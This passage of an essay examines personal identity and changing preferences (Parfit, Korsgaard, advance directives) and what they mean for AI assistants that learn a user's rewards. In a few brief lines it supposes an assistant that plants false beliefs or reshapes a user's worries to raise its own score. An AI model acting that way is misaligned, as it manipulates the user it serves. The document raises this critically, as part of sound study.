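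These conclusions about welfare depend on counting only system 2's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one might say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat system 2's as the actual ones. Suppose we also counted the enjoyment system 1 gets from the extra items, at 1.5 each. Content with *p* = 0.8 adds four items and would score 0 + 6 = 6, while content with *p* = 0 would still score 4. The user's behaviour would be the same, but the best content would now be the most tempting content she will still visit.

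### What could tell the two models apart?

We could also describe the same user as a single agent who has system 2's preferences and loses control with probability *p*. No record of her choices could rule this out, because any behaviour is compatible with any reward function under some planner. To favour one description over the other, we need other evidence or assumptions about how impulses work.

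The kinds of reward that cause preference reversals might help distinguish a general discount curve from an impulse that responds to particular things. A general discount curve predicts that people will be impatient about dull rewards, such as a transfer to a savings account, as well as about chips. If Alice changes her mind only when she can smell the burgers, an impulse triggered by burgers explains her behaviour better. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a discounting model could also explain her behaviour with a separate discount rate for burgers.

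The two-agent description would be more plausible if the impulsive side made plans. Kleinberg's system 1 doesn't look ahead, and it seems odd to call something an agent with wants of its own if it only prompts the next click. But suppose that Alice, while craving a burger, finds out how to get round the block on her assistant and hides some cash for the next time it refuses her. Something in her is then pursuing burgers over time and adapting to obstacles, although a single agent whose priorities change could do the same.

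Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users to compare how long they wanted to stay with how long they did, or to check whether satisfaction falls as visits get longer. In their model, satisfaction eventually declines with the length of the visit if temptation tends to outlast interest (*p* greater than *q*). The answers could show that people regret some of what they do. They are weaker evidence about whether the impulse to stay deserves to be satisfied, because the respondent probably no longer feels it.

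### Testing for an agent

Both descriptions assume that we can recognise an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test in *Discovering Agents*. Under this test, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

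Their simplest example is a mouse on ice. It can go left or right, but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters put the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time and let the mouse learn this, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese goes left.

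The test also distinguishes what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. If the experimenters arrange that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets cheese, and the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, then the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

We can try this test on the patient Alice, who eats salad because burgers make her sluggish. Suppose we truthfully tell her that the canteen has switched to burgers that don't make her sluggish. If she starts eating them, her choice of salad depended on its consequences, and she passes. Next, suppose that feeling well no longer affected how much she enjoyed her later lunches. If she then stopped caring which meals kept her well, she had wanted to feel well only so that she would enjoy those lunches more. Kenton and colleagues expect people to pass reliably,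 partly because we can easily tell them when something has changed.

The result doesn't show how many agents Alice contains. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which one part, the critic, estimates rewards and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. They regard two diagrams of the system as accurate, a detailed one with two agents and a coarser one with a single agent. Their procedure groups decisions by the goals they serve, so it can also merge agents that are clearly separate. It classifies the human and the robot in an assistance game as one agent because they share a reward, a mistake the researchers hope to correct in later work. For the same reason, it can't determine whether Alice at breakfast and Alice at two o'clock are one agent or two agents with the same preference about salad.

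Whether a system passes the test also depends on how long it has to adapt. An existing thermostat fails, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, since they would have built it differently. If Alice orders out of habit, she might take weeks to respond to the new burgers, so she would fail the test at first and pass it in a month. Kleinberg's system 1 fails unless we include the process of learning or evolution that shaped its reactions.

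The procedure is guaranteed to produce a correct diagram only if every agent responds optimally to each change. This is a problem for studying human weakness, since the naive diner does not respond optimally. The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the diagram includes Alice's health but not her enjoyment, the procedure may label health as what she ultimately wants. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram has extra variables for the rules that govern each of its parts, even though a diagram without them describes essentially the same situation. It proposes measuring goal-directedness on a continuous scale instead of classifying something as either an agent or not.

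In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) take a different approach, comparing how well two models predict a record of behaviour, which is the only data they need. A device reacts to what is in front of it according to a fixed table, with some noise, while an agent pursues a goal with occasional lapses. They start from even odds and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device. It classified one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

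In the test most relevant to people, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned around and went to the green one. Compared with the device model, an agent model that allowed goals to change made this path about 700 trillion times more probable, while one with a fixed goal made it about a trillion times less probable. Someone who changes their mind can therefore look like a device to an observer who assumes that goals are fixed. But the calculation can't show how many agents there are, because one agent that switched goals and two agents that took turns would produce the same path.

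Orseau and colleagues describe the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge. Kenton and colleagues object that a method based only on what a system actually does may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. This objection seems right and is a good reason to experiment where possible, but we can rarely change the consequences of people's actions one at a time.

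### Is hunger part of the person or part of the world?

Suppose dinner is worth 5 to Alice when she is hungry and 0 when she is full. If we count hunger as part of the state, she has one reward function that gives both values, and eating doesn't change it. If we instead count hunger as part of the reward function, she has two, and every meal replaces one with the other. In that case, an assistant that brings her dinner influences her reward function, so a rule against influencing people's preferences would forbid bringing it.

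Beliefs raise the same problem. Carroll and colleagues use θ for a person's whole cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how they evaluate events, such as beliefs and emotions. If the assistant tells Alice that the soup contains something she is allergic to, she evaluates ordering soup less favourably, so by this definition her reward function may have changed. Evans and colleagues represent beliefs separately from utility. One of their diners may be walking to a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed, and finding out would change her route but not her tastes. This separation makes it easier to distinguish informing someone from changing what they care about. The broader θ is useful because it also covers a machine that achieves its goal by planting a false belief.

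A reasonable test for whether to treat a condition as part of the world's state is whether the person makes the same comparisons with and without it. After dinner, Alice still agrees that food is worth more to her when she is hungry, and she buys something for breakfast. One reward function can represent her preferences whether or not she is hungry, so hunger can be part of the state. Her worry about her health is different. While she has it, she dreads becoming someone who eats burgers without worrying, and once she has lost it, she is glad to be that person. Putting worry in the state would only let the modeller settle this disagreement by choosing the reward values, and that choice would look like a description of the world.

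### Choosing where the boundaries go

Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that economics and AI research usually take an agent's identity and preferences as given, but engineers have to specify them for AI systems. If a manufacturer updates all its self-driving cars together, using data from each, the cars look like parts of one large system. Yet an owner may expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private. The boundary between agents need not be the same for every purpose. The cars could share all their data but make selfish decisions, or share little data but make altruistic decisions.

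Engineers also decide what a machine remembers. Conitzer suggests that if they erase its memory when it starts to serve a new user, we may think of the machine before and after as two agents. He notes that making a person forget a specific thing is generally impossible or morally wrong.

Some of this also applies to people. Conitzer mentions that economists sometimes debate whether to treat a household as one agent or several, and the best answer may depend on whether they are studying its mortgage or disagreements between its members. People also have a little influence over how much they act like a single agent. If Alice follows the rule that today's lunch sets a precedent, she behaves more like one agent with steady aims than she would without it.

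But when an engineer decides that two cars will pursue separate goals, the decision makes it true, whereas a modeller who decides that Alice's cravings aren't really hers doesn't change Alice and may be wrong about her. The designer of Alice's assistant can choose whether it obeys Alice at breakfast or Alice at noon, but that is a decision about the assistant, and it needs a justification beyond convenience.

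Charlie Steiner's view gives modellers more freedom. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he argues that human values appear only in a narrow range of descriptions, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A machine trained only to predict people would tend towards a lower level, describing cells and signals rather than people with desires. To find values, it would have to adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. Steiner regards this stance as a family of strategies that people use to understand each other, rather than a single model. His view is close to the claim that agents are models we impose on people.

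A commenter replied that a machine could know the lower level and still express someone's values in terms of it. The commenter added that people's brains encode the world differently, yet visitors to a foreign country learn reasonably well what the locals care about. Steiner answered that concepts which agree in ordinary cases can differ in new ones. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep their organs as they are may make the same choices today. If technology advanced far enough, the first might happily become a cyborg and the second would refuse.

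Steiner's example is a good argument against trusting a model merely because it fits everyday behaviour, but some models are still better than others. Temperature doesn't appear in a description of a single molecule, but a thermometer can still give the wrong reading. Similarly, a model in which the diner cares only about donuts is worse than one in which she is avoiding temptation, because it can't explain why she takes the long way round and wrongly predicts that she'd be pleased if the donut shop moved next door. Such evidence can rule out many models of a person, but it can't settle whether to count system 1's enjoyment, because that choice makes no difference to what anyone does.

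## What makes someone the same person, and does it decide whose preferences count?

When Alice's tastes change between January and June, someone has to decide whether her earlier or later preferences should take priority. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and none of their main accounts settles this question by itself. The accounts do affect which reasons one can give for siding with either set of preferences. For example, if Alice is no longer the same person in June, her January instructions came from somebody else, rather than from someone who has since changed her mind.

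### Being one person and being alike

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit uses billiard balls to distinguish two meanings of "the same". Two white balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, its color changes, but it is numerically identical to the earlier ball, meaning that it is one and the same ball. When people say that a woman is no longer the same person since her accident, they usually mean that her character has changed, though she is numerically the same person.

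The distinction affects how a machine should use old records. Suppose that each year there is a one in ten chance that Alice switches between preferring salad and preferring burgers. A choice she made last year matches her present taste with probability 0.9, but a choice from ten years ago matches it with probability 0.55, hardly better than a coin toss. A stranger whose current tastes match hers with probability 0.7 is a better guide to what she wants now than her own choices from five years ago, which match with probability 0.66. Good evidence about Alice therefore comes from people whose tastes resemble her current ones, even if those people are not Alice.

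An instruction, however, may bind an assistant even if the instruction poorly predicts what the person wants now. If Alice told her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food, that instruction may bind the assistant because Alice, unlike a stranger, had the authority to give it.

### Memory, character and degrees

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person's identity extends as far back as their consciousness of past actions. Thomas Reid later objected with the story of a boy who is flogged, becomes a young officer who captures an enemy flag, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. This is impossible if "same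 person" means numerical identity.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, separates two relations that help with Reid's problem. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as between an experience and the memory of it, or an intention and the action that carries it out. Psychological continuity is a chain of such links. If Alice can't remember a certain day twenty years ago, she has no direct memory link to it, but she still has continuity of memory with it if, on every day since, she remembered the day before. The general is continuous with the boy in this way.

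Connectedness comes in degrees, because Alice may share many memories, aims and traits with her earlier self or only a few. Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, described identity as all-or-nothing in its logic but a matter of degree in its nature. He later compared it with kinship, where a parent and a remote cousin are both relatives but the parent is a closer one. He also suggested that people could use "I" for the part of their lives to which they are most strongly connected, and call the rest earlier and later selves. Parfit's selves can last for years, unlike the selves at a single time discussed so far.

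It is less clear that continuity comes in degrees. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, considers the proposal that continuity is only as strong as the weakest link in the chain between a person's earlier and later selves. St Paul, who changed suddenly on the road to Damascus, would then be less continuous with his youth than someone who changed just as much overall through many smaller, erratic shifts. Steuwer finds this implausible and treats continuity as all-or-nothing.

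Parfit also denies that the question "Will that person be me?" must have an answer. He imagines surgeons replacing some proportion of a person's cells with exact duplicates. The patient clearly survives if no cells are replaced, but many people would say that replacing all of them produces only a replica. It is hard to believe that there is a precise percentage at which one person becomes another, and no experiment could find it, since everyone who woke up would remember being the patient. Parfit concludes that in some of these cases we could know everything that would happen and there would still be no answer about identity. We might choose a cut-off for legal purposes without discovering any fact about identity, just as we might decide when a hi-fi with new components counts as a new one.

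### Dividing one person into two

Parfit's best-known argument assumes that a person survives if exactly one future person is psychologically continuous with them and has enough of their brain. Applied to Alice, it runs as follows:

1. People have survived strokes and injuries that cost them the use of half their brain, with little psychological change. Suppose that either half of Alice's brain could support her whole mental life.
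2. Surgeons destroy one half and transplant the other into a body just like hers. Alice survives, because she could survive a brain transplant and could survive with half a brain.
3. Now suppose that the surgeons instead transplant both halves into two such bodies. Two women wake up, each with Alice's character and apparent memories of her life.
4. Alice can't be both women, because they are two different people. Nothing could make her one of them and not the other, because she has the same relation to each.
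5. Her relation to each woman is just like her relation to the only survivor in step 2, which contained everything that matters in survival. So her relation to each of the two women contains it as well.
6. But it isn't true that Alice is either woman. Identity therefore can't be what matters.

Parfit uses "what matters" to mean whatever gives people reason for special concern about their own future, such as fear of pain tomorrow. He offers an analogy to make the conclusion easier to accept. In an imaginary community, children are always born as twins and suffer if they lose their sibling, so parents think it vital for every child to have a twin. When some triplets are born, none of them has a twin, but only because each has two siblings, so their parents have no reason to worry. Similarly, the only reason Alice is not identical to either survivor is that there are two of them.

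Parfit thinks that most of what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness. The division argument does not prove this. Parfit (1993) acknowledges in *The Indeterminacy of Identity* that someone could accept every step of it and still think that what matters is the survival of enough of one's brain.

In a passage Parfit quotes in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, David Lewis claims that we can agree with Parfit about continuity and also with common sense that identity is what matters. Lewis counts two people from the beginning, who share one body and mind until the operation separates them, so each of them survives. Parfit rejects this and says the case seems to involve three people. Lewis's solution is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that whether Alice's assistant has one user or two this morning depends on an operation that might happen next year.

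Mark Johnston accepts step 5 but objects to step 6. He argues that if it is indeterminate whether Alice is either woman, identity hasn't definitely failed to hold, so we can't conclude that it is unimportant. Parfit seems right to reply that if being definitely dead would matter greatly, then not being definitely alive should matter too.

Peter Unger instead challenges the claim that nothing is missing, because he thinks division brings a "loss of focus". For example, two women can't both carry on Alice's marriage and her job. This is a good reason to think division is worse than ordinary survival. But if identity were all that mattered, we should expect division to be as bad as death, and the loss of focus doesn't make it that bad.

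In another of Parfit's arguments, which doesn't involve division, surgeons must replace all of Alice's brain cells with healthy duplicates. They could do it in a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of her brain and inserting its replacement, or in one operation, removing everything before inserting all the replacements. If survival requires the same brain, Alice survives the hundred operations, as a ship survives the gradual replacement of its planks, but dies in the single one. Both methods produce a brain made of the same new cells. Parfit argues that the order of removing and inserting can't matter in itself, so it can't matter that one order counts as survival and the other as death.

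Johnston answers that the order can matter because whether Alice lives depends on it. Parfit thinks this treats the word "survive" as more important than what happens to her. Parfit's argument persuades people who already think Alice's survival is nothing more than facts about cells and mental links, but people who think survival gives those facts their importance have less reason to accept it.

The division case separates personal identity from evidence and authority, though the three always go together in ordinary life. On the morning after the operation, Alice's lunch history would be equally good evidence about both women, and her instruction to refuse fast food would have an equally strong claim on each, even though she can't be identical to both.

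### An animal, a story or an agent

Eric Olson rejects the psychological approach in *The Human Animal* (1997). He argues that each of us is a living organism, which lasts as long as its vital functions continue. On this view, Alice was once a fetus, and she could survive in a vegetative state. If surgeons moved her cerebrum, the upper part of her brain, to another head, she would stay behind without it. Olson's main argument is that an animal with a working brain is sitting in Alice's chair and appears to be thinking. If Alice isn't that animal, two thinkers are sitting there. Many people still feel that Alice would go with her cerebrum. Olson can reply that this feeling reflects what they care about, which need not be identity. Parfit suggests that one could also call persons animals but hold that a human animal goes where its brain goes.

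In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman asks which actions, traits and desires are really a person's own. She thinks philosophers have concentrated on the wrong question, which is whether someone today is the same person as someone yesterday. In her view, a person's own traits and desires, like their actions, are those that belong in their story of their life. The story need not be explicit, but it must make sense to others and fit the facts. Her view is close to what people mean when they say that a craving "isn't really me". But Alice could describe her move from salad to burgers as a decline or as learning to relax, and both stories may fit the facts.

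Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, replies to Parfit by granting, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes Alice one person over time, but argues that Alice still has practical reasons to regard herself as one. Korsgaard starts with Alice at a single moment. The two halves of Alice's brain share one body, so if they disagreed and each sent its own orders to her limbs, neither would achieve anything. They would have to reach some agreement. Also, when Alice deliberates, she sees herself as choosing among her desires for reasons rather than waiting to see which is strongest.

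The same need extends over time, because careers, friendships and healthy habits take years. Alice can pursue them only if she identifies with the person who will carry them on. Korsgaard argues that people are each one person because they have one life to lead, which reverses the usual view. She compares a person to a state. The citizens of a territory become a state by adopting ways to settle conflicts and plan together, and no further entity is needed.

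Korsgaard therefore gives special weight to what she calls authorial connections. A desire that Alice has examined and endorsed is more her own than one that has merely persisted since childhood. Alice can also change drastically and remain the same person if she is responsible for the change, as when she takes a drug to overcome her cowardice because she wants to be brave. If somebody else makes the same change to her character, she may lose the continuity that matters to her. On this account, it matters whether Alice asked her assistant to ease her worries about her health or the assistant did so because satisfied users raised its score.

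Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Kantian replies of this kind fail. Korsgaard herself notes that it can be hard to tell changes people make from changes imposed on them, for instance when someone changes in response to a tragedy. Needing to act as one person also doesn't settle whose preferences to follow. Alice in January and Alice in June could coordinate on either salad or burgers. Similarly, a state needs some procedure for making laws, but most procedures let a later parliament repeal what an earlier one passed.

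The accounts have different implications for the two questions that a designer would ask:

| Account | Whose records are hers? | May her later self overrule her earlier one? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological (Parfit) | Records of selves linked to her by memory, aims and character, with closer links counting for more | More plausibly when the links have become weak, though this doesn't follow automatically |
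| Organism (Olson) | Everything the same living body has said or done | The account gives no answer |
| Narrative (Schechtman) | Mainly those that fit her story of her life | More plausibly when the change makes sense in that story |
| Practical unity (Korsgaard) | Her decisions and endorsed aims more than her unexamined habits | More plausibly when she brought about the change herself |

### A directive signed before dementia

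An advance directive is a person's written instructions for her medical care in case she later becomes unable to decide for herself. The standard philosophical example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described in 1991. She could no longer follow the books she read, but he thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), asked what doctors should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

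Dworkin thought the directive should prevail. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. In his view, Margo still enjoys things but can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view stands. Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people sign directives without knowing what life with dementia will be like for them, and that many never plan their whole lives in the way Dworkin imagined. She also thought the law has good reason to protect a patient who is enjoying her life now. Agnieszka Jaworska later argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things as well as enjoy them, and so keep some of the authority that Dworkin denied Margo.

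None of this requires a disagreement about identity. Dworkin took the woman who signed and the woman with pneumonia to be the same person, and Dresser's objections are just as strong if they are. The case would be easier if the disease had left Margo permanently unconscious. Parfit thinks doctors should follow people's requests to have their hearts stopped in that condition, and Margo would have no later preference that conflicted with the request.

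One could still argue that severe dementia produces a different person, or at least a later self with little connection to the person who wrote the directive. Steuwer uses Alzheimer's as his example of continuity with low connectedness, and argues that low connectedness doesn't reduce our reason for concern. If you learned that you would develop Alzheimer's and then be tortured, you should be as horrified as if you were going to be tortured while well. We can want very much to avoid a change without caring less about the person who has undergone it, just as parents hope that their children will be happy and successful but don't stop loving them if they aren't.

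This seems right about pain, but it doesn't settle the dispute about Margo. If her earlier self should care about the woman with pneumonia, she has a reason to want that woman to be comfortable and enjoy her days. We still wouldn't know whether to follow the directive, because caring about someone is different from having authority over her or giving her authority over oneself.

Ordinary cases show how little follows from identity alone:

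| | The earlier wish prevails | The later wish prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | A smoker begs for cigarettes that he asked a friend to withhold | A patient cancels an operation she agreed to last week |
| Different people | A woman's will leaves her house to charity, although her son wants it | A new tenant cancels the previous tenant's grocery deliveries |

In the top row, the smoker and the patient each remain the same person, but only the patient's later wish prevails, because craving clouds the smoker's judgement and the patient's need not be clouded. In the bottom row, the woman had a right to decide what happened to her house after her death, but the previous tenant had no right to choose the new tenant's food.

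Parfit's own example of an earlier self with a claim is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Normally, a person can release us from a promise we made to them if their judgement is sound. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists, and that her husband can't release her on the young man's behalf.

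The example makes it plausible that treating someone as two selves can strengthen the earlier self's claim. Parfit says that his view supports such conclusions but does not entail them. Later selves might also inherit commitments, as some people think children do from their parents.

In Margo's case, however, the same division into selves tends to weaken the earlier self's claim. The young Russian gives away land that he expects to own. If the woman with pneumonia is somebody else, the earlier Margo's directive refuses life-saving treatment on behalf of a contented stranger, which very few people think anyone may do. If Margo is one person, the directive is at least a decision about her own life, though Dresser's objections to following it remain. Identity therefore affects which justification a directive needs but does not provide that justification.

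### How well do people foresee their own changes?

Directives also rely on people's ability to anticipate what they will later care about. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) tested this with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how their personality, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older recalled for the same decade of life. In a related study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. Van Ryzin (2016) found a similar pattern in the work motivations of public service professionals.

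The main comparison is between different people, and the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Even if their memories were perfect, a statistical problem would remain. Suppose Alice's liking for novelty is equally likely to rise or fall by two points on a seven-point scale. Her best single prediction is no change, although she is certain to change. Across thousands of people like her, the average size of the predicted change would be zero and that of the actual change would be two points, even though no one had an illusion. The result for bands is harder to explain this way, because people who expect their tastes to change unpredictably should still pay less for a ticket ten years ahead. The findings give some support to Dresser's worry that people write directives for a future self they can't picture well, but the size of the error is uncertain.

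In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Strohminger and Nichols reported five experiments in which people judged imaginary cases, such as a patient who had a partial brain transplant and an old friend met again after many years. They judged that losing or changing moral traits affected identity more than any other mental change. Memories, especially personal ones, came some way behind, while changes in perception mattered about as little as purely physical ones. In 2015 the same researchers surveyed 248 relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases. Moral changes again best predicted whether the patient seemed like a different person, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

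Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that such studies measure how similar people think someone is to their former self, not whether they think one person has replaced another. This is the difference between the repainted billiard ball and a second ball. The objection is strong, because relatives who say a patient isn't the same person generally still treat the patient as their mother or husband. Kevin Tobia (2015) also found that people are more likely to say someone has become a different person when he changes for the worse than when he improves. Judgements about whether a patient is "still herself" may therefore partly express approval or disapproval of how she has changed, which makes them a poor basis for deciding whether her present wishes count.

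### Identity is missing from the formalism

The usual mathematics of reward learning doesn't represent any of these accounts. To model people who change, Carroll and colleagues use a set of external states, a set of actions, a set of possible cognitive states θ, a rule for how both kinds of state change, and a reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state. None of these components specifies which person a cognitive state belongs to.

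The omission is explicit in their suggested method for learning these reward functions. The method sorts a large and varied group of people by cognitive state, θ, and pools the answers of everyone who shares the same θ to learn one reward function. It then uses records of many people over time to estimate how cognitive states change. This assumes that different people can be in the same cognitive state, at least as far as their rewards are concerned, and that cognitive states change by the same rules in everyone. It also assumes that the machine can observe θ, which some of the same researchers had to infer from each user's history in earlier simulations.

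Pooling data from people who share θ makes sense for prediction. If θ includes everything that affects how someone evaluates events, people who share it evaluate events alike, and adding their names to the data would not improve the estimate. This is why a like-minded stranger's records predicted Alice's lunch better than her own old records did.

Suppose Margo and another patient, Ruth, are in the same cognitive state. Both enjoy their days and would accept antibiotics. Margo signed a directive twenty years ago but doesn't remember it, and Ruth never signed one. Because they share θ, the method gives them the same reward function, perhaps 10 for treatment and 0 for no treatment, and a machine that maximises it treats both. If Dworkin is right, treating Margo is a mistake, and more data about patients in her present state would not correct it.

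A designer could include the directive in the external state, or score Margo's treatment by the reward function she had when she signed. The formalism allows this because the machine's objective can depend on the whole sequence of cognitive states. But the designer must first decide which cognitive states belong in one sequence, and then which of them should determine the treatment. In a commercial assistant, the sequence would probably be whatever happened under one user account. Several members of a household may share that account, and it stays open however much its owner changes.

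## How can one person choose for selves that want different things?

Before an assistant has to decide which of Alice's selves to obey, Alice faces much the same decision herself. Suppose that in January she can choose between two settings for the year. With option A, the assistant soothes her worries about food, and by June she is content to eat burgers. With option B, it keeps encouraging good habits, and in June she eats well but finds the encouragement tiresome. Alice scores both options in January, and the Alice whom each option produces scores it in June:

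| | January Alice | The June Alice it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: soothe her worries | 2 | 8 |
| Option B: encourage good habits | 6 | 3 |

According to the usual theory of rational choice, Alice should choose the option with the highest expected value, based on what she believes will happen and how much she values it. Here she knows what will happen, but not which column contains the values she should use.

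### The present aim and the whole life

Parfit compared two answers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to the self-interest theory, each person should do whatever would make their own life go best as a whole, with equal concern for every part. According to the present-aim theory, each person should do whatever best achieves their current aims, which need not be selfish or short-sighted. Alice, for example, may care now about her old age. But on the simplest version of the theory, an aim she will acquire only later gives her no reason to act today.

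Option B is therefore the better choice under the present-aim theory, by 6 to 2. Under the self-interest theory, the choice depends on what makes a life go well. If contentment makes a life go well and June Alice will be content for decades, option A looks better, but if health matters regardless of how she feels about it, option B may be better. Carroll and colleagues encounter the same vagueness when they translate the two theories into objectives for a machine. They match the present-aim theory to maximising the person's initial reward function, but find "best in the long run" too unspecific to match to any objective.

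Parfit's main objection to the self-interest theory is that it treats people and times differently, since it requires Alice to care equally about every time in her life but not about every person. Parfit asks why, if she may care less about a pain because it will be somebody else's, she may not also care less about a pain because it will come later. The traditional reply is that Alice will be compensated in June for what she gives up in January, while nobody is compensated for a sacrifice that benefits a stranger. But this reply assumes that identity matters in itself, which Parfit meant his division argument to disprove.

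The present-aim theory has trouble with foreseeable changes of taste. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at age ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but will probably hate it at ninety. A defender of the theory can answer that Erik wants thrills only while he enjoys them, so keeping his money already serves his present aims.

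Some desires, however, do not depend on the person continuing to have them. Parfit wrote that his youthful wish to be a poet was one of these. So is the wish of his young Russian nobleman, who wants the peasants to have his land even if he later wants to keep it. Under the present-aim theory, the young man should sign the document and extract the promise from his wife, and in middle age he should ask her to release him. He would be acting rationally at both ages, yet working against himself. Under the self-interest theory, he should probably never sign if keeping the estates would make his own life go better. That avoids the conflict only by ignoring what he cares about most, which is the peasants' good rather than his own.

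### Choices that change the chooser

Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Big Decisions* (2006) that some choices have no rational basis. A big decision, in her sense, transforms the person who makes it and can't be undone, and the person knows both facts when making it. She tells of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. Eventually he had a child, became boring too, and was happy. His standards had changed from those of someone who dreads being boring to those of someone who doesn't mind. Ullmann-Margalit thinks he had no common standard by which to compare the two lives rationally.

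L. A. Paul added a problem about knowledge in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, such as tasting durian for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes what someone most cares about. Paul argues that becoming a parent is often both. People who try to decide by imagining life as a parent can't score that option, because they can't imagine it accurately. Even if they could, they would have to decide whether to score it by their present or future values. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what that life is like and who they would become.

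Pettigrew instead treats the unknown score as an ordinary uncertainty. Suppose three quarters of the people like Alice who chose option A later scored it at 10, and the rest scored it at 2. Her expected score is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and she can use that figure even if she cannot imagine her contentment. Paul objects that such a choice is inauthentic, because it relies on statistics about other people instead of Alice's own grasp of her future. This objection has some force when the choice is about what kind of person to be. But rationality does not seem to require such a grasp, since patients sensibly rely on a doctor's report of how others have coped with an operation.

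The statistics help only with the missing score. Even if Alice remembers very well what it was like to eat burgers without worrying, and so has no gap in her knowledge, she still has to choose between the two columns.

### Asking the selves one could become

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who would prefer to be single if they married and would prefer to be married if they stayed single. Pettigrew describes a similar case, in which Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would consider the book a failure. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards and wish she had written it. Whatever either of them chooses, they will later prefer the alternative, so neither can follow the advice to choose what they will later prefer.

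Bykvist's solution starts from the claim that how you would feel about a life if you weren't leading it is irrelevant to what you should do. Suppose that the person, if married, would score marriage at 4 and single life at 6, and if single, would score marriage at 7 and single life at 3. We ignore the 6 and the 7 because they are scores for lives the person wouldn't be leading when giving them. That leaves the married person's 4 for marriage and the single person's 3 for single life, so marriage scores higher. This assumes that the two scores are on a common scale.

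For Alice, the same comparison uses only the June column, and option A wins by 8 to 3. This result is uncomfortable because the assistant produced the contentment that counts in favour of A. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bykvist's approach requires trusting the judgements of future selves, which is questionable when someone else may have shaped them. The approach suits a decision about marriage better, provided that no one steers the person's feelings about it.

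### A weighted sum

Pettigrew came to the problem after struggling for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child. He expected that parenthood might change his values, and saw no reason to decide by only his present values or only his future ones. In a later essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a collective of selves that together make up the person called Richard Pettigrew. In his project description at the University of Bristol, he compares choosing for these selves to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea level, which people commonly do by taking a weighted average.

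The values that someone has at one time are their local utilities. To get the utilities with which to make a decision, Pettigrew averages the local utilities of the person's past, present and future selves. If *s* is one way that things might turn out, including how the person's values would develop, then the value of an action *a* is

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P_a(s)\sum_{i}\alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a).$$

Here $U_{s,i}(a)$ is how highly the self at time *i* scores doing *a* if things turn out as in *s*, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is that self's weight. The weights in each *s* add up to 1. $P_a(s)$ is the probability the person now gives *s* if they do *a*. Only the utilities need averaging, because a person's present beliefs, if rational, already reflect any evidence from their beliefs at other times.

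He supports averaging by comparing it to ordinary decisions under uncertainty. You can imagine a version of yourself for each way the world might be, each certain that the world is that way. The expected utility of taking an umbrella is the average of the utilities these selves would assign to it, weighted by how likely you think each self is to be right. So anyone who maximises expected utility already averages the judgements of possible selves. This makes the method look natural, although the imagined selves differ only in what they believe about the world, while Alice's selves differ in what they want.

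Leaving out her past selves for the moment, Alice's totals depend on the weights as follows:

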